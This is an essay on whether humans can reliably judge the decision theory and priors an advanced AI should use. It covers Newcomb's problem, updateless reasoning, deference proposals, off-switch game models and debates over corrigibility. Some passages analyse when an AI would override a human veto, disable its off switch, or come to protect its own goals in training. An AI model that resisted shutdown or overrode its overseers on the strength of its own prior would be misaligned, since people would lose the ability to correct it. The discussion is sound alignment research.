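# Whether humans are competent judges of decision theory and priors

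## The questions to be judged and what a competent judge would be

An agent that has to act under uncertainty needs a decision theory and a prior as well as goals. A decision theory is a rule for telling which option is rational, given the agent's beliefs and values. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it sees the evidence in question, which it then uses to revise them. People use both half-consciously, and in ordinary life it rarely matters which decision theory a person has, because the main candidates agree about decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella or take out a mortgage. The choice is more of a concern for an advanced AI, because someone has to build the decision theory and the prior into the system, or tell it how to find them, and it will face some situations where the candidates disagree.

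Suppose an AI system has to deal with an exact copy of itself on another computer, and the two cannot communicate. Each can cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, except that two copies of one deterministic program, given the same inputs, must do the same thing. If the system counts only what its own act causes, it defects, since nothing it does affects the other machine. If it treats its act as evidence of what the copy is doing, it cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the case to show how unsettled decision theory is. They ask what should happen if the other machine runs the same algorithm in a different programming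 language, or behaves the same way only 98% of the time. They think such questions matter because practical agents will have to deal with others who act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of them.

The system cannot wait for philosophers to agree about decision theory and priors. Either its designers settle these questions beforehand, people settle them later after more thought, or the system settles them itself. Which option is wise depends a good deal on how well people judge these questions.

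### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about the disagreement mostly through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined the agent and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

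| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, counting only what the act causes. The money is already in place, so let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, so the same p goes into both sums:

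One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is. The calculation does not include the predictor's accuracy, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes even against a predictor who is certain to be right.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, counting everything the act is evidence for. It uses the probability of each state of the opaque box conditional on the act, that is, the probability of the state and the act together divided by the probability of the act. If the predictor is right with probability R about both kinds of agent, the sums become:

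One-boxing: R × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At 90% accuracy, the evidential expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is ahead whenever 2R × $1,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, where R is the predictor's accuracy. R therefore only has to exceed 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that this threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes, and that it rises to 0.55 when the large prize is just ten times the small one. It is not obvious that anybody's instincts follow this threshold. Nozick presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes, although the evidential expected payoffs are then $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would take only one.

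The evidential calculation also requires R to be correct for this particular agent, given everything the agent knows. Neal illustrates this with a story from other writers, in which the contestant is a graduate student in philosophy and the predictor has asked her only whether she is one. Her classmates favor two-boxing. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, and she should take both boxes on either theory. The theories conflict only if the agent cannot work out the prediction in this way.

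The usual objection to choosing the act that brings the best news is a medical case. A genetic lesion makes people more inclined to smoke and also more likely to get cancer, while smoking itself, in the standard version, does no harm. Learning that one smokes is then bad news, so a simple application of EDT rules out smoking, even for someone who enjoys it and cannot change whether they have the lesion. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats this case as relatively uncontroversial and Newcomb's problem as far more contested. But both cases fit a general pattern described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, in which the worse act goes along with a good state of affairs that it does nothing to bring about. Anyone who would take one box and also smoke therefore needs to explain why the cases differ.

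Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer throughout. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. The participant could not then tell whether she was the real person or the simulated one, and if she were simulated, her choice would cause the prediction, so CDT recommends taking one box. Simulating a human this way is science fiction, but anyone who holds a copy of a computer program can run it in advance and watch what it does. The argument does not extend to two copies that merely act alike, and Neal thinks defection is correct in the prisoner's dilemma under the usual assumptions about motives. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda, Soares and Fallenstein call defection a mistake that standard causal reasoning makes because it neglects the logical connection between two identical programs.

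### Choosing a policy before the evidence

Updateless decision theory is the rule of following the policy that looked best before any evidence came in. The programmer Wei Dai set out the idea in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which puts the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm that can see its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and must choose an output. An updateless agent ranks whole mappings from possible inputs to outputs, then gives the output that the best mapping assigns to the input it received. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) traces the idea of choosing between policies to work by the philosopher David Gauthier in the 1990s. A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows how this changes an agent's choices. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the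 agent for $100. On heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails. Agents following CDT or EDT keep their money, because they reason from what they now know. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 less half of $100).

The same case bears on reflective consistency, a property that writers on AI care about. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not want to replace its own way of deciding after examining it. Agents that follow CDT or EDT are not reflectively consistent in this case, because they refuse to pay when the time comes but would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand. An AI in that position has an incentive to rewrite itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on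 LessWrong, the forum where Dai published, calls this inherently risky. The AI may therefore not keep the decision theory that engineers install.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can accept that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. On this view, wishing to have been a different sort of agent does not prove that one is choosing badly now. The dispute is therefore partly about how much weight reflective consistency deserves, so an AI's designers cannot use it as a neutral test.

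Updateless reasoning also has a drawback. It ranks policies by the probabilities the agent held at the outset, so it makes sense only if the agent could foresee every situation that might arise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this point and observes that the approach works when the prior already contains all the possibilities. Its results therefore depend heavily on the prior.

### Priors

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

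P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior. The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds on the hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose two people watch a coin land heads ten times in a row, and both wonder whether it has two heads. A fair coin does this once in 1,024 tries and a two-headed coin does it every time, so the evidence multiplies each person's odds that the coin is two-headed by 1,024. One person thinks the coin belongs to a conjuror and starts with a probability of 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. Her odds become 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. The other thinks the coin came from a shop till and starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000. His odds become 1,024 to 99,999, a probability of about 1%. They saw the same tosses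 and both did the arithmetic correctly, so they disagree only because they started with different probabilities.

More tosses would bring the two observers closer to agreement. After another ten heads, the doubter reaches 91% and the other observer is almost certain. Someone could also pick up the coin and look at the other side. But neither remedy is available for every question. If two hypotheses predict the same observations, the evidence multiplies the odds between them by one, so each person keeps the odds they started with. Evidence also can't raise a starting probability of zero.

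An AI's designers face this choice in a general form. A well-known proposal, made by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Soares and Fallenstein credit it with real insight but point out that it treats the agent as separate from the world it is learning about. When they wrote, it was an open problem how to define a simplicity prior for an agent that is part of that world. They found the same problem with probabilities for logical and mathematical statements, which any reasoner with limited computing time has to guess at before it can prove them. Several people had proposed priors for this purpose, but none seemed fully satisfactory, partly because it was unclear which properties such a prior should have.

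### Why the usual checks give out

An experiment would not settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, though experiments often settle disputes about method. If somebody built the predictor and tested a thousand people, most one-boxers would leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand. Both sides already expect this, so the result would not change either side's mind. One-boxers take it as the measure of a rational choice. Two-boxers answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that the fair comparison is between people who faced the same contents in the opaque box, among whom two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more.

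In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, Spencer describes a further reply by the collection's editor, Arif Ahmed. Ahmed agrees that one should compare people with equal opportunities, but he counts anything as an opportunity if the agent's confidence in it varies with what the agent currently intends to do. By that standard everyone in the room had the same opportunities, and the one-boxers are richer after all. Spencer is unconvinced, since one could improve a person's opportunities in this sense just by deluding them. The two sides therefore also disagree about what makes a comparison fair, and counting the money does not settle that either.

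Sjölander complains, with some justification, that writers in the field keep claiming that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He judges a theory by the average payoff that would result if a policy-maker instilled it in a whole population. In Newcomb's problem, on his assumptions, CDT does better than EDT only if moving people from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that ratio is a tenth of a percentage point, so EDT is the better theory to teach if the predictor can detect people's decision theories even slightly. This result is useful to a policy-maker, but it is much less clear that it should guide someone already facing the boxes, who can no longer affect the forecast. Sjölander does not expect everyone to accept his framework.

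Mathematics doesn't settle the matter either. Representation theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain constraints acts as though it were maximizing expected utility. James Joyce proved a very general one in 1999, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it yields either CDT or EDT depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

Priors can be partly checked, because a forecaster who handles many questions with known outcomes builds up a track record. No such record is possible for hypotheses that no observation can tell apart. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research group Forethought, gives the example of a universe that is billions of years old and one that came into being five minutes ago, complete with fossils and memories. Nearly everyone is confident of the first, though nothing they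 could observe supports it over the second. This is mildly encouraging about human priors, but it is an easy case in which people happen to agree, and some philosophers suspect that the harder cases have no right answer.

### Deference and fixed settings

Designers who do not know which decision theory and prior an AI should use can still choose who or what will decide. With fixed settings, they build in a decision theory and a prior and do not leave them open to later human judgment. With deference, the AI uses the ones that humans judge to be right, or would judge to be right after reflection. Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) between specifying a decision theory directly and specifying it indirectly, as the one people would have wanted the AI to use if they had thought about it for long enough.

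In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes deference more precise. The textbook recipe assigns a value to each possible world and has the AI take the action with the highest expected value. This recipe depends on both disputed items, a decision theory and a prior, because it needs an account of which worlds would follow from an action and a probability for each of them. Christiano proposes assigning values to actions instead. The value of an action is how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection, an imagined process in which people think longer, with more knowledge and help, before they judge. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected value of this kind. People would work out during the reflection whether to reason causally or evidentially, and from what prior.

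Reflection can't settle everything in advance. The AI needs some probabilities to estimate what the people would conclude, and Bostrom's indirect version uses an interim decision theory during the search for the final one. Deference therefore needs a few fixed settings to get started. In practice, the two approaches differ in how much the designers fix and whether later human judgment can overturn it.

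### Three senses of competence

Deferring to humans is a good idea only if they are competent. "Competent" can mean several things, and arguments on this subject tend to shift between its meanings.

The most obvious meaning of competence is accuracy. An accurate judge gives correct answers, as a good radiologist does, and we normally test accuracy by comparing the answers with the facts. Nobody can do this for Newcomb's problem, so the evidence about accuracy has to be indirect. Disagreement among philosophers is one sort of evidence. If the problem has a single right answer, a large share of the philosophers who have taken a side are wrong, whichever answer is right.

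A judge can also be competent by having a method that corrects its errors. European astronomers in 1500 were badly wrong about the planets, but their field turned out to have ways of discovering this. Christiano's proposal depends much more on error correction than on accuracy, because the AI acts on what people would think at the end of a long process, not on what they think today. For that to go well, more thought has to remove mistakes more often than it entrenches them. Bentham's Bulldog raises a doubt about this for AI reasoners, and it applies equally to humans. Careful reflection may only make a person's beliefs consistent, in which case someone who starts out wrong will stay wrong. Similarly, a reflectively consistent agent has no wish to change its way of deciding, but that way of deciding may still be a bad one. Neal remarks that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.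 This might mean that philosophical method does not correct errors here, that it corrects them slowly, or, as Neal thinks, that people have been discussing the problem too abstractly.

Competence can also mean standing, the right to decide. Voters and patients who refuse an operation have standing without first having to show good judgment. A current dispute in legal scholarship is about competence in this sense. Cox (2026) describes "humanists", who hold that people in court have a right to a human decision, and "machinists", who reply that they have a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. She adds that human judges sometimes do not know what they ought to do. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues along machinist lines that, on a number of plausible views, a system of decision-making is desirable because of the quality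 of its decisions and not because of democratic input. Readers who accept such a view will give standing little weight, while those who reject it can hold that an AI might owe obedience even to people who are rather poor judges of priors, at least where those people bear the consequences.

A finding can be strong evidence about competence in one of these senses and almost irrelevant to the others. An experiment in which people misjudge probabilities when rushed counts against their accuracy. It doesn't show whether they would catch the mistake given a week and some help, and it has no bearing on whether the decision was theirs to make.

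Five positions on the role of human judgment compete:

- An AI can leave both its decision theory and its beliefs to what people would conclude after idealized reflection, as Christiano argues.
- Human philosophical judgment is too unreliable to carry that weight, a worry in keeping with the complaint of Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, that academic philosophers as a community are overconfident in their reasoning.
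- Designers should work out a sound decision theory and prior and fix them in advance, a position that can draw on the warning of Soares and Fallenstein that it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is.
- AI systems should do the judging, because they are likely to come closer than humans to the right answers, which is what Bentham's Bulldog expects on important moral questions.
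- There is no correct answer for anyone to be competent about, a conclusion that gains some support from the suggestion in *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test*, a forum post, that the two camps may not really be disagreeing about what they think they are.

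## The case for leaving these questions to human reflection

Christiano's argument for deference starts from an instruction that he would like to give an AI but can't state. In *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, he supposes that a function U captures his preferences by giving a value to every possible world. He doesn't know U, so he defines it indirectly: U(w) is how good he would judge the world w to be after an idealized process of reflection. He would then like a powerful AI to choose the action a with the highest value of

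E[U(w) | do(a)]

This is the textbook recipe, which needs a decision theory to interpret "do(a)" and a prior to supply the probabilities.

He therefore replaces U with U′, which scores actions instead of worlds, and has the AI choose the action with the highest value of

E[U′(a)]

What remains in the formula is the AI's uncertainty about the score that people would give the action on reflection.

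Suppose an AI faces Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, before people have decided which decision theory is correct. Assume that, after reflection, they would score each act by the dollars their favored theory expects from it. One-boxing would score $799,000 more than two-boxing if they settled on evidential decision theory, and $1,000 less if they settled on causal decision theory. The AI should therefore take one box if it gives the evidential conclusion a probability above 1 in 800. So the AI can act sensibly while the question is open, as Christiano hopes. But this calculation assumes that a dollar of expected value under one theory is comparable to a dollar under the other, and people would have to decide on reflection whether that is right.

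Christiano admits that the move feels like a bit of a cheat, but replies that it leaves the algorithmic problem unchanged, since any successful AI has to reason about the consequences of its actions somehow. It avoids the philosophical risk of committing to a definition of the expectation that may turn out to be wrong. A companion essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, applies this reasoning to priors. The procedure that searches for the highest-scoring action may implicitly rely on a prior about logical facts. But an AI of this kind would give later AIs whichever prior people would approve of on reflection, rather than try to make them use its own, so people could correct a bad starting assumption before other systems adopted it.

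The proposal also requires less of reflection than it first appears to. People would probably have to become radically different and wiser to judge a whole future, which might span billions of years, but they only need to know what an AI knows to judge its actions well enough to guide it. Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. With enough reflection people could find out which, but to guide the AI they only need to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and thinking time. If the AI can't foresee a consequence of an action, it also can't foresee that people would like the action because of that consequence.

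This is still a demanding standard if the AI knows far more than people do. Christiano's preferred practical version trains the AI on verdicts people actually reach, perhaps after a week of work with existing AI systems. He calls it a big open question whether this would leave them well enough informed. Decades of debate have not settled Newcomb's problem, so a week of work with AI systems is unlikely to settle it.

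### Which decision theory the finished system follows

Even if people reflect well, their decision theory may not be the one that governs what an AI does. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) points out that two decision theories are involved when an AI maximizes a score from an overseer. The overseer uses one to compute the scores, and the AI uses another to pick the act it expects to score best. He assumes a single decision, an overseer who knows everything the AI knows, and scores that estimate the value of the outcome.

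In one version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer sees how much money the AI has made and bases the score only on that, so the AI in effect maximizes money by its own decision theory. An evidential AI takes one box and a causal AI takes both, whichever decision theory the overseer favors. In another version, the overseer never sees the money and scores only the act. Because the act causes the score directly, both AIs agree about which act will score best, and they choose the one the overseer's decision theory recommends.

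Christiano's U′ scores actions, so Oesterheld's result adds a condition to the proposal more than it refutes it. To leave decision theory to the overseer, designers must have the overseer assign scores before seeing the outcome. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow the AI's learning. Developers who reward outcomes instead would be relying on whatever decision theory the AI happens to have, perhaps without noticing.

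Christiano's own reservation concerns the AI's internal structure. A superintelligent AI is unlikely to list every possible action, score each one and take the best. It may have to think about how to think, for example. "Maximize the expected value of U" might be a very useful principle for organizing such a system, and maximizing U′ might not be a satisfactory alternative. Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory today. He also thinks the case is weaker and subtler than people often assume, and he is not yet convinced that we can't delegate decision theory to an AI.

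*Abstract approval-direction* is a little more confident. It argues that people would give any bad action a low score, so a poor decision theory inside the AI could do damage only by causing irreversible trouble while the AI was choosing a single action. Christiano's only example is extortion. Somebody might run many copies of the AI's memory-management unit in settings that reward forgetting, and so threaten the real one into losing a critical fact. He doesn't take this very seriously. But his argument requires a system that actually selects the actions with the highest U′, and he lists as a separate concern that building one may be nearly as hard as the whole problem of controlling AI.

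### Whose beliefs the AI should act on

A different proposal would have the AI learn what people value and then pursue those values using its own beliefs, which may well be better than theirs. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against this in *Policy Alignment*. He claims that such an AI could do things that the person it serves would reject, even if it had learned the person's values without error. The value-learning AI chooses the act with the highest total, over all possible worlds, of

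P_AI(world, given the act) × U_human(world)

Demski's alternative, policy alignment, replaces the AI's probabilities with the human's:

P_human(world, given that the AI does this act in its present state of information) × U_human(world)

The two rules differ most clearly when the AI and the humans have very different priors. Suppose a plan looks excellent by the AI's probabilities and terrible by the humans', and there is no time to test who is right. The value-learning AI carries out the plan because it expects the result to be good by human standards, while the policy-aligned AI doesn't because people wouldn't want it to. Demski concedes that a value-learning AI might have set up safeguards against this situation, since people want a say in big decisions about their future.

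Another of his examples is counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin. An AI with the first million digits in memory knows the outcome from the start and refuses to take part. Someone who knows only a hundred digits would want it to accept. A very broad prior with no information about our world might fix this, but it may also make some strange universe more probable than ours, and an updateless AI that starts from it might agree to serve alien values on Earth in return for benefits in that universe. Demski concludes that the right prior for an updateless AI is the human one.

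He also doubts that an AI could separate a person's beliefs from their values. Someone who takes no precautions against floods may think floods very unlikely, or may care very little about what happens in one. Their choices fit both explanations equally well, however many choices the AI observes. An AI that discards the beliefs and keeps the values may be relying on a distinction that the person's behavior doesn't show.

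Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects in the comments that human beliefs are often bad, and gives the example of a lottery. If the AI knows the winning numbers but has no chance to explain how, it should surely buy the ticket, even though its user would object. Demski answers that the user is judging a policy. A user who thinks the AI is well calibrated about lotteries will want it to buy tickets when it is confident, while one who thinks it is poorly calibrated has no reason to. In the same way, the AI may use any algorithm whose beliefs the user trusts more than their own.

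This answers a good part of the worry, but it relies on people trusting the right methods. If they wrongly distrust a sound method, the AI won't use it. Dai adds in the comments that whether the AI should use a person's prior depends on what probabilities are. If there is a correct prior, he would want the AI to find and use it, but if a prior expresses how much a person cares about each possible world, he might want the AI to learn his. Demski himself doesn't fully accept updateless decision theory, and he accepts policy alignment only to the same extent.

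Another commenter suggests a compromise in which the AI acts on its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice would differ too much from what people would approve of. Whether the AI has good reason to ask depends on how reliable people's answers are.

### How reliable the human judge has to be

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is good for a human but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human approves exactly those actions that benefit her, so the robot never does worse by asking, and it does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action would help or harm her.

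*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. By the assistant's estimate, the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. That means there is a 60% chance that she benefits, by 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she loses, by 20 on average.

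Booking: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10

Asking a perfect judge: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the stakes. She then approves only a fraction 1 − e of the good bookings and lets through a fraction e of the bad ones:

Asking: 18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 18 − 26e

Asking the judge is better than booking outright as long as the judge's error rate, e, is below 8/26, or about 31%, so a judge who is wrong a quarter of the time is still worth asking.

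The tolerance shrinks quickly as the AI becomes more confident. In Neth's second case, the AI thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel.

| AI's belief about the value | Acting | Asking a perfect judge | Asking a judge who errs with probability e | Asking is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 18 − 26e | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% |

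Alice may be as good a judge in the second case as in the first, but the AI now expects bad bookings to be rare and mild. It therefore expects little benefit from her veto, and when she objects, it will probably conclude that she is mistaken. That is reasonable if the AI's prior is reasonable, but an AI with a strange prior may override people for terrible reasons. Neth argues that this defeats the purpose of the game, which was meant to make AIs defer without anyone having to worry about the details of their priors. The problem is worse when the prior itself is in dispute, because an AI with a bad prior may never ask the people who could have corrected it.

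The 31% figure also assumes that the AI asks only once, that asking has no downside in itself, that the AI maximizes expected utility, and that Alice's answer is binding. The last assumption matters because, if Alice errs 2% of the time in the second case, the AI would book the hotel whatever she said, so it loses by asking only if it has to obey her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the human must be the AI's only source of information about what she wants. Otherwise the AI may have reason to disable its off switch, learn what she wants from another source, and then decide.

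The value of asking a human also depends on which decisions she gets wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. In the first case, such a judge might toss a coin whenever the plan's value lies between −10 and 10, and otherwise always be right. She is wrong 10% of the time, and asking her yields 17.5. Asking a judge who errs at random 10% of the time yields 15.4. A judge whose only error is to approve every plan worth between −40 and −30 is also wrong 10% of the time, but asking her yields only 14.5.

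There is little reason to expect the more benign pattern in decision theory. The main theories agree about everyday choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella or take out a mortgage, so someone with a mistaken theory answers those well and goes wrong in unusual cases, such as dealings with copies and predictors, where an AI might have a great deal at stake. A judge with the wrong theory would also give the same wrong answer each time a problem came up, whereas a judge who misreads one hotel may be right about the next.

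Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an AI should sometimes not defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Neth's other reason an AI might not defer is that it might not value learning. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off, but it assumes the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer to stay ignorant, because evidence is sometimes misleading. An AI that thinks its own updating might go wrong can also prefer ignorance, and a sensible AI probably would think this, since exact updating is computationally intractable. Neth also notes that the theorem fails under both CDT and EDT when the agent's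 acts are correlated with the state of the world, as in Newcomb's problem. An AI's willingness to consult people about decision theory may therefore depend on the decision theory it already has.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a rational human and free, one-off feedback. They prove that if either party knows everything the other knows, that party can safely decide alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, the best arrangement is for the AI to decide some cases and the human to decide others. In one example, only the human knows which operating system her computer runs, and only the AI knows which system a piece of file-deleting code was written for. Code for the old system does little harm on the new one, but code for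 the new system crashes the old one. The AI does best if it runs old-system code without asking and asks before running new-system code. This gives an average payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 if it always asks.

Applied to decision theory and priors, the result depends on what people know that an AI doesn't. If there is a correct decision theory, and an AI can find it by reading the same arguments that philosophers read, people may know nothing that the AI doesn't, and in the model it then has no reason to ask them. If the right decision theory for an AI depends partly on what the people it serves would endorse, they have information that the AI lacks. Christiano's proposal is much easier to defend on the second view.

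### Careful overseers and the next few steps

Shah's case for deferring to humans does not require them to be good at philosophy yet. He makes it in the discussion under Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), which argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Shah puts most of his hope in corrigible AI, meaning AI disposed to accept correction from its overseers. He argues that overseers who care about philosophy will worry that their values might drift, because many people already do. If they make this concern clear to the AI and are sufficiently risk-averse, a corrigible AI will take care not to corrupt their values. It can also help them with metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and what makes a method of answering them reliable. The AI can hold back questions that might distort the overseers'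 judgment until they have a theory of which questions do so.

Shah also argues that many of these dangers have little to do with AI. People who don't know how to be properly cautious already have that problem, and a corrigible AI could help them with it. Dai replies, among other things, that an AI may help much less with philosophy than with technology. They don't settle this, and Shah concedes that he has no good arguments for his optimism and cut it from his newsletter for that reason. He does offer one argument, that over the past few centuries philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has corrupted people's values. But he immediately adds that people whose ancestors' values had been corrupted would not see it that way.

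His defense also assumes that developers can build a corrigible AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Christiano's view that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility a stable outcome, but notes that training might instead produce AIs that protect their own goals. It finds that no result yet shows which is right. Shah's position is best read as a plan for what to do once that problem is solved. Read that way, it is fairly attractive, because it needs overseers who are careful and willing to wait, and they are easier to find than people who are right about Newcomb's problem.

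*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), by Joe Carlsmith, is about how long these questions can wait. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity. He agrees that a good future probably requires getting decision theory right, along with questions about consciousness and ethics. But he denies that anyone has to solve these questions now, or to "meta-solve" them, that is, be confident about what procedure would lead to a solution. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, and that this has always been their situation. His view requires less than Christiano's, since Christiano's AI needs some account of the reflection whose results it is trying to predict.

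Carlsmith's argument depends on what kind of AI people build. His preceding essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that even minor flaws could be a problem in an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. Much more error is tolerable in an AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and it can often ask when it is unsure about a subtler question. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time, and Carlsmith thinks such mistakes are catastrophic only if they lead humanity permanently down the wrong path. He would therefore first build AIs that reliably avoid going rogue, and then use them to help with the more delicate questions.

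Decision theory fits this plan less well than most of philosophy. Carlsmith lists it, along with manipulation, among the exceptions, because AIs that approach decision theory in the wrong way could cause catastrophes in conflicts and negotiations. An AI that bargains with other AIs is already acting on some decision theory, even if no one chose it, and it may have no time to consult a human when threatened. A commenter on the essay raises the broader concern that AIs might overtake people in most fields while lagging behind in philosophy, and that by then it could be too late to pause.

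Both objections concern the timing of Carlsmith's plan. Designers can postpone a final answer about decision theory, but in the meantime they have to give any negotiating AI a provisional one. They could limit the damage from a bad choice by keeping such systems out of high-stakes bargaining, or by requiring human approval before an AI makes a threat or a binding commitment. These measures don't require anyone to know the right decision theory, but they do require people to recognize a bad bargain before the AI has committed them to it.

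## The case that human philosophical judgment is too unreliable

Recognizing a bad bargain also takes philosophical judgment, and Dai doubts that people have enough of it. His argument from philosophical difficulty, which he posted in February 2019, is brief. Filled in with points he has made elsewhere, it goes like this:

1. A good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and these questions are hard for humans.
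2. People answer such questions badly. When they can't check their ideas with an experiment or a proof, their opinions tend to drift apart, as they do in politics and religion.
3. An AI that defers to people acts on their answers, or on its forecast of the answers they would reach.
4. The AI therefore inherits their errors.

His examples include decision theory and priors. He thinks people are still confused about how to apply expected utility to bargaining, and about what priors are or should be, many decades after these ideas first appeared. Shah accepts much of this, and considers humans fairly good at technological progress but fairly bad at philosophical progress.

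An AI of the kind Christiano proposes would inherit only the mistakes that survive reflection. Dai's argument therefore requires that people's philosophical mistakes persist despite training and careful thought, not just that they are common. Researchers have tested whether some of these mistakes do.

A commenter called William_S suggests that it might be very hard to settle philosophical questions well enough for the best possible future, but much easier to settle them well enough for a pretty good one. Dai agrees that people might get lucky. For example, he fears losing influence over universes bigger or richer than ours, but such influence may turn out to be impossible or not worth having. Still, he doesn't think anyone trying to reduce catastrophic risk should rely on luck. William_S concludes that the argument is a good reason to put more effort into philosophy, but doesn't show that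 a pretty good future requires great progress in it.

That seems right for philosophy in general. It is less reassuring about decision theory, where a mistake could cause its harm in a single negotiation. A similar point applies to whether a good future needs philosophers to converge or only needs well-designed institutions, which Dai discusses in an interview with Forethought. Good institutions may let people live with their disagreements, but an AI that has to answer a threat still has to act on some decision theory.

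### Five routes to a good outcome

Dai at first saw three ways for AI to turn out well despite the difficulty of philosophy, and other people later suggested two more. In his post, he objects to all five together, arguing that something will probably go wrong along the way because human values and judgment are easy to corrupt, developers face competitive pressure, and coordination is difficult. He raises more specific doubts in his comments and other writings.

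- **People solve the important problems in advance** and program the answers into the AI. Dai thinks it unlikely that anyone can predict all the urgent philosophical problems AIs will face, let alone solve them beforehand.
- **People solve metaphilosophy**, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build this understanding into the AI. But metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people haven't made much progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, Dai expects AI to be of little help.
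- **The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans**, or runs simulations of them. The most obvious way to do this with machine learning seems to him riskier than leaving the work to humans, and he knows of no better proposal.
- **Humanity stops technological progress** after AI but before colonizing space, and spends thousands or millions of years reflecting. This would take an extraordinary degree of coordination, and Dai thinks people would probably need to keep it up for at least a century.
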